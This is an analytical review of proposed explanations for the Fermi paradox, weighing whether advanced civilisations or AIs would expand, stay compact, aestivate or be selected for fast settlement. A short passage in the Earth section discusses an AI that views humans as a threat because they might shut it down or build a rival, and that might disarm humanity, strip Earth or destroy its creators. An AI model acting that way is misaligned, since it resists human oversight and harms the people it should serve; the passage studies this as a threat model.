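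Walton shows that machines would evolve once they began to spread, but this doesn't explain why a contented machine like Rees and Livio's would send out its first probe. He also finds it implausible that an AI aggressive enough to destroy its creators would then never expand. But an AI with a satiable goal could destroy its creators and still not expand, if it saw them as the only threat to its goal and had enough resources nearby.

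Rees and Livio's argument has its own weakness, because a mind can have reasons to expand without natural selection. A mind that evolution never shaped could still work out that a second star would make its archive safer. By Hart's standard, the argument also explains an empty sky only if nearly all artificial minds stay at home. A later section discusses how selection might favour the exceptions.

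### A civilisation that wants information

In his dual-goals hypothesis, Lane accepts instrumental convergence but still predicts few colonies. He assumes that we can't know an alien civilisation's ultimate goals but can expect it to want self-preservation and resources. An advanced civilisation could meet its material needs at home with solar power or fusion, recycling and a stable population. Since carrying matter between stars would take more resources than producing it locally, the only resource it would want from elsewhere is information.

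Some of that information concerns danger. A civilisation that might survive for billions of years could treat a threat a million years away much as we treat one a century away. Lane expects it to hide, watch planets where technology might develop, and destroy any civilisation that became too dangerous. Until then, it would study these planets, because their biology, inventions and art could be new even to a far more advanced society. These would keep changing, so a single visit wouldn't be enough.

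Lane therefore expects self-copying probes throughout the Galaxy but no colonies beyond those needed to guard against local risks. In his example, a civilisation near the Galaxy's centre launches 50 probes, each of which builds ten more. At an average of 1% of light speed, including the time for copying, they would spread across the disc in about five million years. He places each probe at the centre of a sphere 100 light-years in radius and allows three rounds of copying, but the last round would produce only about 50,000 probes, enough to cover a fifth of the disc in a single layer. Two more rounds would produce enough to cover the disc's full thickness.

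This civilisation would want only a limited amount of matter but would still have machines everywhere. The theory is therefore a much stronger argument against large-scale settlement than against expansion. It also holds only if a civilisation has no goals beyond the two instrumental ones. Lane sees no reason for a home world to spend resources on colonies that send nothing back, and says human governments have never colonised on a large scale for the colonists' benefit. But founders who wanted as many good lives as possible would have such a reason.

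Lane also applies the argument from secrecy unevenly to probes and colonies. Lane thinks a captured probe would be a serious threat only if it revealed where its home is, while the discovery of one colony would probably give away all the others. But probes that send information home also risk revealing where home is, and colonies could in principle take the same precautions as probes.

### Popov and Ivliev on rational AI

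Popov and Ivliev disagree about whether a rational AI would still want to expand. Popov made his case in "AI Rationality as an Explanation of the Fermi Paradox", published in the Russian newspaper *Troitsky Variant* in May 2026. According to Ivliev, Popov expects that once a civilisation becomes too complex for its members to manage, it will hand strategic decisions to AI.

Ivliev agrees that a rational AI would not expand for prestige, but replies that whether expansion is rational depends on the goal. An AI that rejected a galactic empire could still want backups, or a few outposts that might prove useful later. He estimates that a 10 kg probe at 1% of light speed would have 4.5 × 10¹³ joules of kinetic energy, about what a perfectly efficient one-square-kilometre solar collector near Earth would gather in nine hours. At one launch a year, it would take 10,000 years to send a probe to each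 of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years. His range of a million to a billion outposts assumes that every successful probe builds two or three others.

His test for whether this is worthwhile is

pV > c,

where *p* is now the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilisation confined to one place, *V* is the value it places on its survival and heritage, and *c* is the cost of the programme. Since the cost is so small, almost any civilisation that values its future should pass. Ivliev uses the same test against the idea that advanced minds would prefer to spend everything on computing at home. They would have to face no risk at all, he argues, or not care about the long term.

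The test is convincing for the first few backups, but it compares having a programme with having none, so it doesn't show that 10,000 colonies are better than ten. By the earlier formula, with *c* reduced to 4 × 10⁻²¹ for his slower probe, insurance would justify 10,000 colonies only if each one's chance of survival were about 0.4% or less, and a billion only if it were below about one in 30 million. Once a civilisation has enough backups, computing at home could easily be a better use of its energy than building another.

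Scientific observation is a better reason for going farther, because a new biosphere may contain something that the others didn't. A civilisation could also let its probes keep copying themselves because stopping them wasn't worth the trouble. But Ivliev expects slow, controlled copying, with the founders able to shut down any outpost. That control would be weak across the Galaxy, since an order could take up to 100,000 years to arrive.

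Popov and Ivliev could therefore both be right about a civilisation that wanted only to survive. It would make some interstellar backups but have no interest in a galactic empire. This is a problem for Ivliev's explanation of the Fermi paradox. He argues that since expansion takes so few resources and is so useful, the absence of alien probes near us suggests that no old civilisation within reach of the solar system ever developed self-sustaining, AI-controlled industry in space. But if 10,000 civilisations had each stopped at 3,760 colonies, they would occupy only about one star in 2,700 in the Galaxy, and might easily have missed ours.

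Ivliev answers that civilisations differ, so even if most refused to expand, a small minority could fill a large region over millions of years. That minority would need a stronger motive than insurance, such as curiosity about every living world, fear of rivals or a linear goal. Popov can rule these motives out only by showing that a rational AI would reject them along with prestige.

### Whether it would leave Earth alone

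An agent that expanded into space would not necessarily spare the planet it came from. Frank Tipler claimed in 2015 that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that an agent can take both the distant resources and the nearby ones. Anyone arguing that it would spare Earth would have to show that stripping the planet would leave the agent worse off.

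They think this would be hard to show. A square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre of the Earth's surface holds another 100 million. The living matter on 45 square kilometres therefore contains as much energy as the kinetic energy of a 10 kg craft travelling at a tenth of light speed. An agent that started on Earth could use these resources to build its first factories and launchers long before it had any resources from another star.

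It could also destroy life on Earth without landing a machine there, by capturing all the Sun's light and leaving the planet in darkness. Letting Earth keep its sunlight would mean giving up 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. For an agent with a linear goal, this is a real loss, equal to the kinetic energy of about 44 of those craft every second. But an archive-keeper with enough backups would gain almost nothing from the extra energy, so even a slight preference for a living Earth could save it.

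However, not every preference about a region would preserve it. In the Bit Universe, an agent that cares about a region turns as many of its bits as it can into 1s and burns nearly all the rest. An AI that cared about Earth could likewise rebuild the planet to suit its own idea of a good one, which need not include what humans want.

Others have argued that powerful AI systems would prefer to trade and cooperate with humans. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent does so only while it gains more from cooperation than it would from force. They think it is reasonable to expect cooperation as long as the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

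A satiable agent might want nothing that humans own and still see them as a threat, because they could try to shut it down or build a rival AI. The agent could move to another star to get away from them, but the people left behind could still build a rival and send it after the agent. The agent might decide it was safer to disarm humanity before leaving.

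## Reasons to stay small or to wait

A civilisation that could settle the Galaxy might still do better by staying compact, or by claiming resources now and leaving them unused for a trillion years. Several authors have offered arguments of this kind to explain why we see no other civilisations. A launch would take so little of such a civilisation's energy that it would need a strong reason not to expand. That reason would also have to apply to nearly every such civilisation to explain why we see none.

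### The compact city-state

Ćirković contrasts two kinds of advanced civilisation. An "empire-state" spreads from star to star and keeps adding territory and inhabitants. A "city-state" stays in its home system, perhaps with a few neighbouring ones, and works on using what it has more efficiently. He argues that most civilisations become city-states:

1. Advanced civilisations become postbiological, meaning that machines or uploaded minds replace organisms. The urge to breed and fill every habitat then loses its hold, because it came from natural selection.
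2. Such a civilisation mainly wants to process information well.
3. Beyond a certain size, signal delays, limited bandwidth and noise make it less efficient.
4. Its home system has enough energy to last for cosmological periods.
5. It therefore stays compact, and watches the rest of the Galaxy with small probes.

Signal delays illustrate the third premise most clearly. Light takes about four hours to get from the Sun to Neptune, but a question sent to Sirius would not be answered for 17 years. To a mind that thinks a million times as fast as a human, that wait would feel like 17 million years. Colonies are also hard to control. An empire needs forces large enough to hold them, and Ćirković worries that its rulers would turn those forces on their own citizens. He regards totalitarianism as one of the few dangers that could still ruin an advanced civilisation, though he claims only that empires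 are somewhat more prone to it.

For the fourth premise, he points out that the gravity of a dead star's remnant could supply at least ten times as much energy as fusion, so a civilisation would not necessarily have to leave even when its sun died.

Communication delay matters only if the distant parts have to work together. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) makes this distinction. Remote settlements are worth much less if value depends on contact, such as knowledge that the whole civilisation shares, but they are still worth having if value lies in the happiness or beauty of each place. Founders who fear that a colony may become a rival have a better reason to stay compact, because that danger doesn't shrink as they grow richer.

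Efficiency does not always reduce the demand for stars either. Suppose a civilisation learns to get *e* times as much out of every star. On the utility curves described earlier, one more star is then worth about

e^(1−η) · n^(−η)

to an agent with *n* stars. If efficiency rises a hundredfold, a further star becomes a hundred times as valuable at η = 0, ten times as valuable at η = 0.5, and no more valuable at η = 1. At η = 2 its value falls to a hundredth. Better technology therefore makes an agent with a linear goal keener to expand, and only an agent whose returns already diminish steeply becomes more content at home.

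Ćirković also objects to settlement on ethical grounds. Settlers would contaminate or replace any life they found, and he doubts that they would have the right to do so when they could live well at home. This is a reason to avoid inhabited worlds, but it would not protect lifeless systems unless the civilisation also valued leaving them alone.

### Smaller and denser

The futurist John Smart takes the preference for efficiency further in his transcension hypothesis. Computers become faster and use less energy as their parts shrink and move closer together. Smart expects every advanced civilisation to make its computers ever denser, ending in something like a black hole. If increasing density always brings greater returns than expanding into space, the civilisation turns inwards and disappears from view.

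The argument works well for a single calculation whose parts constantly exchange results. Shrinking the gap between two processors from a metre to a millimetre makes each exchange a thousand times faster, whereas a second computer at Sirius would take at least 17 years to return a result. But density has a limit, because the Sun's mass would become a black hole if it were packed into a sphere three kilometres in radius. An agent near that limit would need more mass to do more computing, and most of the mass is at other stars. If the work divides into independent parts, an agent can benefit from both denser computing and more mass, since a technique that makes the Sun's matter a million times as productive does the same for the matter at Sirius.

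Ćirković (2009) later reviewed explanations for the silence in *Fermi's Paradox*, grouping Smart's idea with others in which civilisations become something we would not recognise. He thinks such ideas are too vague to tell whether they solve the problem. For instance, it is unclear why a civilisation that turned inwards would leave no machines outside, even to guard it.

### Growth that cannot last

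Haqq-Misra and Baum base their sustainability solution on human history. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. A civilisation can sustain growth in consumption only while production keeps up.
2. Production on Earth is at most constant, and human populations that grew exponentially have often exhausted their resources, as may have happened on Easter Island.
3. Other civilisations probably face similar limits.
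4. They therefore slow down or collapse, and fast-growing ones don't last long enough for us to notice.

Haqq-Misra and Baum conclude that an empty sky is evidence against civilisations that keep growing exponentially, but is compatible with slower-growing ones and with the survivors of a collapse. They cite the !Kung San of the Kalahari as people who are clearly intelligent but not expansive. They also expect the human population to peak at about nine billion around 2075.

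However, settling another star can be sustainable by their own definition, because a colony adds production as well as consumption. The slow civilisations would also have to be extremely slow. Ćirković's review gives the median age of Earth-like planets in the Milky Way as 6.4 billion years, about 1.9 billion more than Earth's, with an uncertainty of 0.7 billion. If intelligence takes as long to evolve elsewhere as it did here, a typical civilisation has had a 1.9-billion-year head start. To cross 100,000 light-years in that time, a frontier has to advance at only 0.005% of the speed of light, or 16 kilometres a second, which is equivalent to one hop of ten light-years every 190,000 years.

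The required growth rate is just as low. Going from one star to 100 billion over 1.9 billion years takes average growth of about one part in 75 million a year, which is too slow to count as unsustainable. Fast settlement doesn't depend on exponential growth either. Vallstrom's plan for a galaxy like ours allows for the limits that space puts on growth. In that plan, probes travelling at a tenth of light speed from a star near the centre reach the whole galaxy in about 500,000 years, provided that colonies build new probes quickly.

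Collapse could explain the silence only if it reached every colony, including those that had lost touch with the rest, and left ruins we have not found. Haqq-Misra and Baum accept that such a "graveyard civilization" might leave evidence, and recommend searching the solar system for old probes. Vallstrom doubts that collapse is common enough to matter, because he regards war, pollution and exhausted resources as failures of cooperation and expects that societies old enough to cross the Galaxy will have learned to avoid them.

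### Enough energy at home

A civilisation might also stop expanding because it has no use for more energy. Ravi Kopparapu and colleagues make this case in a 2024 paper described by Centauri Dreams. They imagine 30 billion humans, nearly four times today's population, who all have a high standard of living and get all their energy from sunlight. They would use much less energy than their planet receives from the Sun. Kopparapu concludes that a civilisation which keeps its population and consumption steady may never feel compelled to cross the Galaxy, though it might settle nearby stars.

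If each person used 10 kilowatts, roughly the present American rate, 30 billion people would need about 3 × 10¹⁴ watts. That is less than 0.2% of the sunlight that falls on Earth and less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. Such a civilisation would also be hard to see. Kopparapu and colleagues calculate that a large future space telescope 30 light-years away would need several hundred hours of observation to detect silicon panels covering 23% of a planet's land.

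These figures show that a large, rich population doesn't need a star's whole output, but it might still have reason to settle another star. The paper challenges readers to think of a use for so much energy. For an agent that values good lives, the obvious use is to support another 30 billion people, and then 30 billion more. The first step wouldn't be hard for a modest civilisation either. The 10 kg craft described earlier, with fission braking and an inefficient launcher, would take as much energy as the 30 billion people use in six minutes. The 500-tonne replicator would take as much as they use in about seven months.

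### Vallstrom's explanation

Vallstrom makes the most direct use of diminishing returns. In the version of his paper dated November 2026, the argument runs as follows:

1. The benefits of extra material resources diminish until they are insignificant.
2. An agent with plenty therefore loses little by sharing and can gain a partner, so evolution favours cooperation more strongly as wealth grows.
3. Artificial minds that evolve, in the broad sense of the word, are under the same pressure.
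4. A cooperative society needs a good reason to do anything with a very large impact, and a Type III civilisation would have an enormous impact for almost no benefit.
5. So nobody builds one.

He illustrates the second premise with an example about hunters. A hunter who has killed a large animal has little use for the last of the meat, while a neighbour who caught nothing may starve without it. If she shares and the neighbour later does the same, both survive. Luck matters a great deal in hunting. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, hunters of large game succeeded on average once every 37 hunting days in the wet season.

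Vallstrom then looks for signs that people become more cooperative as they grow richer. World income per head has risen by about 1,400% since 1820. During parts of that period, homicide rates have fallen, women have gained political power, and people in many countries have become more tolerant and more concerned about the environment. In one experiment, wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did. He also cites the worldwide fall in birth rates as a sign that abundance need not lead to rapid reproduction.

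Some of his best evidence comes from experiments that vary how much is at stake. In a dictator game, one player alone decides how to split a sum of money with another. As the sum grows, the first player gives away a smaller share. People are also more willing to lie when they can gain more by it. This fits his theory, because a given sum matters less to someone richer. But it also means that people behave well when they have little to gain by behaving badly. The Galaxy is a small gain only for an agent whose returns diminish. To an agent with one star and a linear goal, it is worth 100 billion times what the agent already has, and these experiments suggest that such an agent would be at its least cooperative. The evidence on cooperation therefore supports the conclusion only if the first premise already holds for every agent.

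The human record raises another problem for his argument. People became more considerate and cooperative during the same two centuries in which their income rose fifteenfold and they came to consume far more. Cooperation also helps societies build large things. Above all, it is a way of treating others. It would stop an agent from taking a star that somebody else needs, but an empty system has nobody in it to cooperate with. To leave that system alone, the agent would also need to believe that large-scale change to lifeless matter is bad.

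Minds that never had hunter-gatherer ancestors may also lack the hunters' reason to share, which is that each will sooner or later depend on the other. An agent with the secure output of a whole star may never need a neighbour's help, and help from ten light-years away would take at least ten years to arrive. Vallstrom points out that large language models generally cooperate, but in one of the experiments he cites, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly did. Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated weakly, and GPT-4o failed to cooperate. Developers have long since replaced all three. As he acknowledges, these systems also learned from human writing, so their behaviour isn't evidence independent of the human example.

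### Reading motives from the silence

Vallstrom also uses the silence as evidence about what old civilisations value. He assumes that such civilisations probably exist or have existed, and that their morals have evolved along with their technology. Since we see no Type III civilisation, he infers that they choose not to build one, and that we should probably not aim to either. He also counts the silence against utilitarianism, because utilitarians with enough power should have come to Earth to relieve suffering.

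The inference fails without his first assumption. Suppose someone starts out equally confident in three possibilities: nobody else is out there, many civilisations exist and all hold back, or many exist and some expand. An empty sky is certain under the first two and, say, 1% likely under the third.

| Possibility | Before looking | After seeing an empty sky |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else is out there | 33.3% | 49.8% |
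| Many civilisations, all hold back | 33.3% | 49.8% |
| Many civilisations, some expand | 33.3% | 0.5% |

The lack of any sign of other civilisations raises the probability of both restraint and solitude by the same factor. Only independent evidence that old civilisations are common could favour restraint over solitude. Vallstrom cites a survey in which 86.6% of 521 astrobiologists agreed that extraterrestrial life is likely, but that life could be bacteria. Ćirković is more careful, and says that the absence of empires only weakly supports his city-state model.

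Even if old civilisations are common, we can't infer from their silence why they hold back. They might be cooperative, frightened or unable to travel. It is circular to cite the silence as evidence of cooperation in particular and then use cooperation to explain the silence.

### Sleeping until the universe cools

The aestivation hypothesis gives a different reason for inactivity. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that civilisations may be waiting for the universe to get colder, much as aestivating animals sleep through hot summers. In their account, civilisations expand first, taking control of a large volume of space before they go quiet.

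The argument starts from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information requires at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy, where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the waste heat and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. A computer can in principle carry out most steps reversibly and avoid this cost, but it has to erase bits when it corrects errors or clears memory for reuse. The natural place to dump the heat is the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the early universe, which is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. As space expands, this radiation cools towards a floor of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees, which it will reach in some 1.4 trillion years. A joule saved until then could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. Sandberg and colleagues note that the mass of the Earth alone, turned into energy at that time, would power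 more computation than the whole observable universe could if someone burned it now.

In practice the gain would be smaller. Below about 10⁻⁸ degrees, which the background will reach in around 270 billion years, quantum effects cause more errors than heat does. Waiting until then would multiply the computation by about 300 million.

Dormant agents would be hard to detect because they would have little reason to interfere with the stars. Stars lose so little of their mass as light that the agents could leave them burning and still keep nearly all of it.

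An agent with a satiable goal would gain little by waiting so long. A factor of 10³⁰ is about 100 doublings. At η = 2, the first doubling provides half of all the utility the agent could gain by waiting, and it takes only about 14 billion years. In arguing for aestivation, Sandberg and colleagues accordingly assume that nearly all goals benefit from more resources.

These agents also have to be extremely patient. Spread over 1.4 trillion years, the gain is a return of about one part in 20 billion a year, and any higher discount rate makes it better to start at once. Sandberg and colleagues reply that a sleeping civilisation experiences no delay, so it may discount only the time it is awake. But it could still lose everything while asleep. If the chance of losing its stores is higher than one in 20 billion a year, an agent with a linear goal should use them now. The sleepers would need backup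 copies and machines to guard them.

### Why Bennett, Hanson and Riedel think there is no need to wait

A more serious problem lies in the physics. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that a computer need not dump its waste into the background radiation at all. Erasing a bit moves disorder, or entropy, out of the computer, and any system that isn't yet as disordered as it could be can absorb it. The shortfall is called negentropy. A store with entropy *S* and maximum possible entropy *S*max can absorb

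(Smax − S) / (k ln 2)

erased bits. The temperature of the background radiation appears nowhere in this formula, so the number is the same today as it will be in a trillion years.

An engine running on the heat that flows between two blocks of matter at different temperatures can power the erasures and put the entropy into the colder block, until both blocks are at the same temperature. Sandberg and colleagues had acknowledged that an ordered store could make erasures possible, but thought that making one would take work unless it occurred naturally. Bennett and colleagues reply that natural stores are everywhere, because today's universe is full of temperature differences, such as those between hot stars and cold planets.

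Waiting begins to pay only when an agent has used up all these differences and has nothing left but lukewarm matter in a colder universe. If the matter has temperature *T*ʀ and heat capacity *C*, and the background is at *T*, the agent can erase

N = C / (k ln 2) × (Tʀ/T − 1 − ln(Tʀ/T))

bits before the temperatures even out. For matter at 300 degrees above absolute zero and a background at 3 degrees, the expression in the second pair of brackets is about 94. If the agent waits until the background falls to 1.5 degrees, it is 194. An impatient agent takes the 94 at once, which cools its matter to 3 degrees. When the background later falls to 1.5 degrees, it can get only another 0.3.

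Even at that stage, the agent could instead build a large, empty, insulated box and trap some of the background radiation inside. The box would be another store under its control, so the agent could exploit the difference between the box and its matter without losing anything to the outside. It could repeat this as long as it found material for more boxes. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the agent has no incentive to sleep until it controls all the matter it can reach and has fully exploited it. The cooling of the universe therefore gives it an extra reason to expand, since even cold, inert matter can be made into boxes.

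They admit that their model crudely treats the background radiation as an unlimited bath with a falling temperature, and warn that a more realistic treatment could undermine both their argument and the one they criticise. In Overcoming Bias' *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson adds that computers use less negentropy per step when they run slowly, so an agent that wants to run them slowly should start as soon as possible to have the most time. It would also have to stay active to defend itself.

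An agent that wants as much computation as possible should be active now if the rebuttal is right. If the rebuttal is wrong, the Galaxy may look inactive even though someone already controls it. In neither case does the agent have a reason to forgo the resources of other stars.

### One exception is enough

Each of these explanations has to meet Hart's standard of stopping every civilisation, because a single one that expands can fill the Galaxy. If each of 1,000 civilisations independently stays at home with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. The last column of the table shows how likely each civilisation must be to stay at home for there to be an even chance that none expands.

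| Independent decision-makers | Chance that all stay if each does with probability 0.99 | Probability each needs for an even chance of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.933 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.9931 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.99931 |
| 100,000 | about 10⁻⁴³⁶ | 0.9999931 |

The last row matters because a civilisation may contain many groups that could launch a probe. If 1,000 civilisations each have 100 such groups, all 100,000 groups and their successors need a reason to stay. Sandberg and colleagues accept that one unusual civilisation, or one group within it, is enough to break this kind of explanation. They likewise note that even if some civilisations are content to stay at home and wait, impatient ones could still be visible.

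A government could reduce the number of decision-makers by controlling who may launch. This is a problem for Ćirković's argument, because he favours the city-state partly on the grounds that an empire's forces might be used to oppress its citizens. If a city-state let its people do as they liked, some would eventually emigrate, and it would need very thorough surveillance to prevent every small group from launching a 10 kg machine at any time in a billion years.

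In his 2009 review, Ćirković applies this standard to explanations of every kind, preferring those in which a few causes act on many civilisations at once. A gamma-ray burst, an intense flash of radiation from an exploding or colliding star, might wipe out life over much of the Galaxy, so a single event would explain many silent planets. Nuclear war is a weaker explanation by this standard, because each civilisation would have to destroy itself separately. He considers the sustainability solution and his own idea of compact civilisations open to the same criticism.

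Defenders can answer that the decisions aren't independent. Light has the same speed everywhere, Landauer's principle applies to every computer, and the returns to resources may diminish for everyone. Vallstrom relies on this when he attributes the silence to what all old societies have in common. If there is a probability *q* that some shared reason stops everyone, the chance of silence is at least *q*, however many civilisations there are. With *q* at 10%, silence is more than 2,000 times as likely as in the independent case.

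However, a shared reason does little to explain why every civilisation stays if it only makes each one more reluctant to leave. If it raises each civilisation's probability of staying from 0.9 to 0.99, the chance that all 1,000 stay rises from about 10⁻⁴⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁵. That chance would be 37% if each probability were 0.999, and 90% if it were 0.9999. Defenders therefore have to show that the shared reason leaves almost no exceptions, even among agents with unusual goals.

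The physics that all agents share doesn't seem to give them all a reason to stay small or to wait. On the earlier figures, a star supplies many times the energy a launch uses, so settling it is worthwhile whatever the curvature of an agent's utility function. Diminishing returns could restrain all agents only if all agents had them, and no law of physics rules out a goal that is linear in resources. If self-replicating probes are impossible, that would restrain all agents, but not because of diminishing returns.

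Enforcement could also make civilisations act alike. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that an old civilisation might ban self-replicating probes throughout its territory to protect the resources it was saving, and that this would look like universal restraint to anyone inside. The threat of losing the stars it already had could deter even an agent with a linear goal. But the enforcer would need its own machines across the Galaxy to catch one small probe leaving any of 100 billion stars, so at least one civilisation would have to expand first.

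## Selection for expansion and the cost of racing

Suppose most agents in a galaxy want only a few stars, and a small minority want to move outwards as fast as they can. Given enough time, the minority's descendants will hold the frontier, because everyone else will have stopped or fallen behind. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) builds an economic model around this idea. Its title refers to the further worry that settlers racing each other to empty stars might use up much of what they are racing for.

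### Seeds and oases

Hanson treats space as empty apart from scattered "oases", such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis, grows into a colony and sends out more seeds. Each colony chooses which kinds of oasis to aim for, how long to grow before it launches, how many seeds to send, how fast and how far they fly, and how well to harden them against dust and radiation. These choices pull against each other. A longer stay pays for more seeds but loses time, and a faster or harder seed takes more resources to launch. Hanson combines them in one number, the seeds that each colony can expect to deliver alive:

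G = R(T − x/v) / [C(v, h) · A(x, v, h)],

where *T* is the time from one landing to the next, *x* the distance a seed flies, *v* its speed and *h* its hardness. The flight takes x/v, so the colony has T − x/v to grow, and *R* is what it has to spend on seeds by then. *C* is the cost of one seed, and *A* is the number that must set out for one to survive. A colony that launches 1,000 seeds, of which one in 500 survives, has G = 2.

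At the edge, nearly every oasis is empty, so a line of colonies advances at an average speed of x/T. Colonies with G = 2 double in number each generation, which is more growth than a line needs to continue. A line that launched a little earlier or aimed a little farther would have fewer survivors but would pull ahead, and could keep doing so as long as each colony left at least one successor on average. The colonies at the edge therefore end up being those with the highest x/T that still allows G = 1. If such a colony launches 1,000 seeds, about 999 of them die.

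Losses that heavy strongly favor sturdier seeds. If the risk per light-year is constant and doubling a seed's sturdiness halves it, the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive falls to its square root. A million of the sturdier seeds would then do as well as a trillion plain ones, so a colony would be willing to use up to a million times as many resources to make each sturdier seed as it would for a plain one.

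The model also implies that, with a constant risk per light-year, colonies at the edge don't launch until their growth has begun to slow. Hanson argues that if the first settlers behaved like those at the edge, they would not leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth here had slowed. This agrees with Shulman's point that investors do better at home while the economy is doubling quickly.

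### Which values reach the frontier

Selection acts on goals as well as on launch schedules. Hanson finds that colonists in a steadily moving wave have infinite patience about investments whose returns keep up with the wave. An ancestor that discounted the future at 1% a year would leave few descendants in such a wave. He also expects colonists to be nearly indifferent to risk, because a behavior shared by many scattered seeds can survive the loss of most of them. He makes an exception for disasters that strike a whole region at once.

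An agent that is indifferent to risk in the number of its descendants has a linear goal, so linear goals matter at the frontier even if they did not matter among the founders. As the earlier arithmetic showed, even an agent with steeply diminishing returns has reason to send a probe to the next star, but it has much less reason to gamble nearly everything on getting there a year sooner. Agents with steeply diminishing returns may therefore be the majority and still hold none of the frontier.

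### What the wave leaves behind

Colonies that fall behind the leading edge of the wave find more of the nearby oases already taken. Each generation then stays longer before launching, cares less about being near the front, and falls further back. Its seeds still fly faster than the wave's average speed, because that average includes time spent at stops. As competition increases, seeds try kinds of oasis that the leaders passed over, but oases where growth is too slow never become worth landing on.

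Hanson expects very few colonists far behind the wave. Those who remain share their ancestors' values, so they hurry to catch up and have no interest in slow projects such as surrounding a star with collectors. He compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the trunks. A region the wave had crossed could contain untouched systems like ours and vast amounts of unused starlight. It should lack any resource that supports rapid growth, and it might contain abandoned mines, launchers and failed seeds. There should be a wall of new colonies somewhere beyond the region, perhaps very far away.

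The quiet interior is the weakest part of the model. Selection can work only if colonists' values vary, but then some would want to stop and use a star slowly, and behind the wave nobody would be competing with them for it. Hanson says that slower waves might follow the first and use what it left, but that they could be ignored if they moved at substantially less than 79% of its speed, since they would then have filled less than half its volume. This gives the model some support if the first wave is still nearby, but if it crossed our region a billion years ago, even a wave at half its speed has had time to follow.

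### What selection needs

The fastest expanders take over only if settlers vary in how they expand, their colonies inherit these differences, many generations pass, and no authority can stop a colony that breaks away. Hanson assumes all four conditions, and also that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so it belongs to whoever lands first.

How much time selection needs depends on the size of the advantage. A faster line spreads sideways along the frontier as well as outwards, but the frontier itself keeps getting longer. If the line appears at a distance r₀ from the origin with a fractional speed advantage δ, then by distance r it has spread to each side through an angle of

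θ = √((1 + δ)² − 1) · ln(r/r₀).

The table applies this formula to a line that starts at a single colony 10 light-years out, on a frontier that advances by short hops. It models the Galaxy as a flat disc centred on the origin, and the reachable universe as a sphere.

| Speed advantage | Share of the frontier at 50,000 light-years | Share of the frontier at 16.5 billion light-years |
|---|---|---|
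| 10% | all | all |
| 1% | 38% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 12% | 21% |
| One part in a trillion | 4 in a million | 2 in 10 billion |

A lineage that is 10% faster takes over the whole frontier before it reaches the Galaxy's rim, but one that is 1% faster holds little more than a third of the frontier when it gets there. The Galaxy would therefore fill before selection for small improvements in speed was complete.

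Longer hops weaken selection further. Hops of ten light-years give 5,000 generations between the centre of the Galaxy and its rim, but a civilisation that can launch directly at every star needs only one. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) contrasts expansion by hops with his earlier work with Armstrong, in which probes fly straight to other galaxies and have few generations in which to evolve.

Selection also requires inheritance to be imperfect enough for differences to appear. Shulman argues that machines can resist mutation far better than animals can, because they can compare several copies of their instructions and correct errors. If three independent checks each missed one faulty copy in a million, one fault in 10¹⁸ would get through, and filling the Galaxy takes only about 10¹¹ copies. Deliberate changes are harder to rule out, because a colony that learns something new may have good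 reason to revise its plans, and designers who forbade this would also prevent it from correcting their mistakes.

### Peaceful survivors and police

Sagan and Newman thought selection would work in the opposite direction. In a 1983 passage that Hanson quotes, they argue that violent societies do not survive long after inventing apocalyptic weapons. The societies that do survive must have learned mutual respect, which must extend to "every state and every individual" within them. The societies that last long enough to settle much of the Galaxy are therefore the least likely to do so aggressively. The astronomer Michael Papagiannis similarly expected that only civilisations that had given up material expansion would survive the limits to growth.

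Both arguments describe a test that a civilisation faces while everyone lives in one place. Once it has colonies light-years apart, a reckless colony can destroy itself without harming the others, so the test no longer protects anyone else. Reaching an empty star first also takes no aggression, and a gentle society whose probes flew 10% faster than its neighbour's would get there first just as surely as a brutal one.

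Police would be a more direct remedy. If self-replicating probes are as dangerous as Sagan and Newman thought, every civilisation has reason to destroy any that it finds. But a probe with a head start is hard to catch. If a rebel probe leaves at 99% of light speed and a police craft follows a year later at 99.9%, the chase takes 110 years and covers about 110 light-years. By then the rebel could have landed somewhere and copied itself. If both craft fly at the fastest speed that engineering allows, the police never catch up. Sandberg notes that a group with enough of a lead can settle galaxies that cosmic expansion puts beyond its pursuers' reach.

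An authority does better if it acts before anyone leaves. It could build all the first probes, give them the same instructions and limits on copying, and prevent private launches until the nearby stars were occupied. Direct launches would help, because colonies would not need to launch their own probes, and the authority would have fewer chances to lose control. The main difficulty is political, because the authority would have to keep control of the home system for long enough. The arrangement also would not bind anyone who started elsewhere.

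### Shulman's patient settlers

In 2012 Shulman asked how much an agent would lose in such a race by caring about something other than speed. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as quickly as possible.

The Eudaimonians can behave exactly as the Locusts do until they have reached the most distant galaxies they can, and only then start creating happy lives. Their probes only need to carry an extra instruction to do this. A probe already needs an enormous store of technical knowledge and star maps, so Shulman estimates that the instruction would be perhaps a billionth of its data. Since data is only a small part of a probe's mass, he suggests that the instruction might slow it by one part in a trillion. By the time the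 Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind.

Any advantage, however small, would eventually win if space were infinite, but the reachable universe is too small for a tiny advantage to matter. By the earlier formula, an advantage of one part in a trillion moves the boundary between the two civilisations by less than two thousandths of a degree over their whole expansion. Chance collisions with dust would make more difference. Shulman also expects the race to become less wasteful over time, because resources spent on extra speed are worth less when few empty stars remain, and the last systems settled need not burn any.

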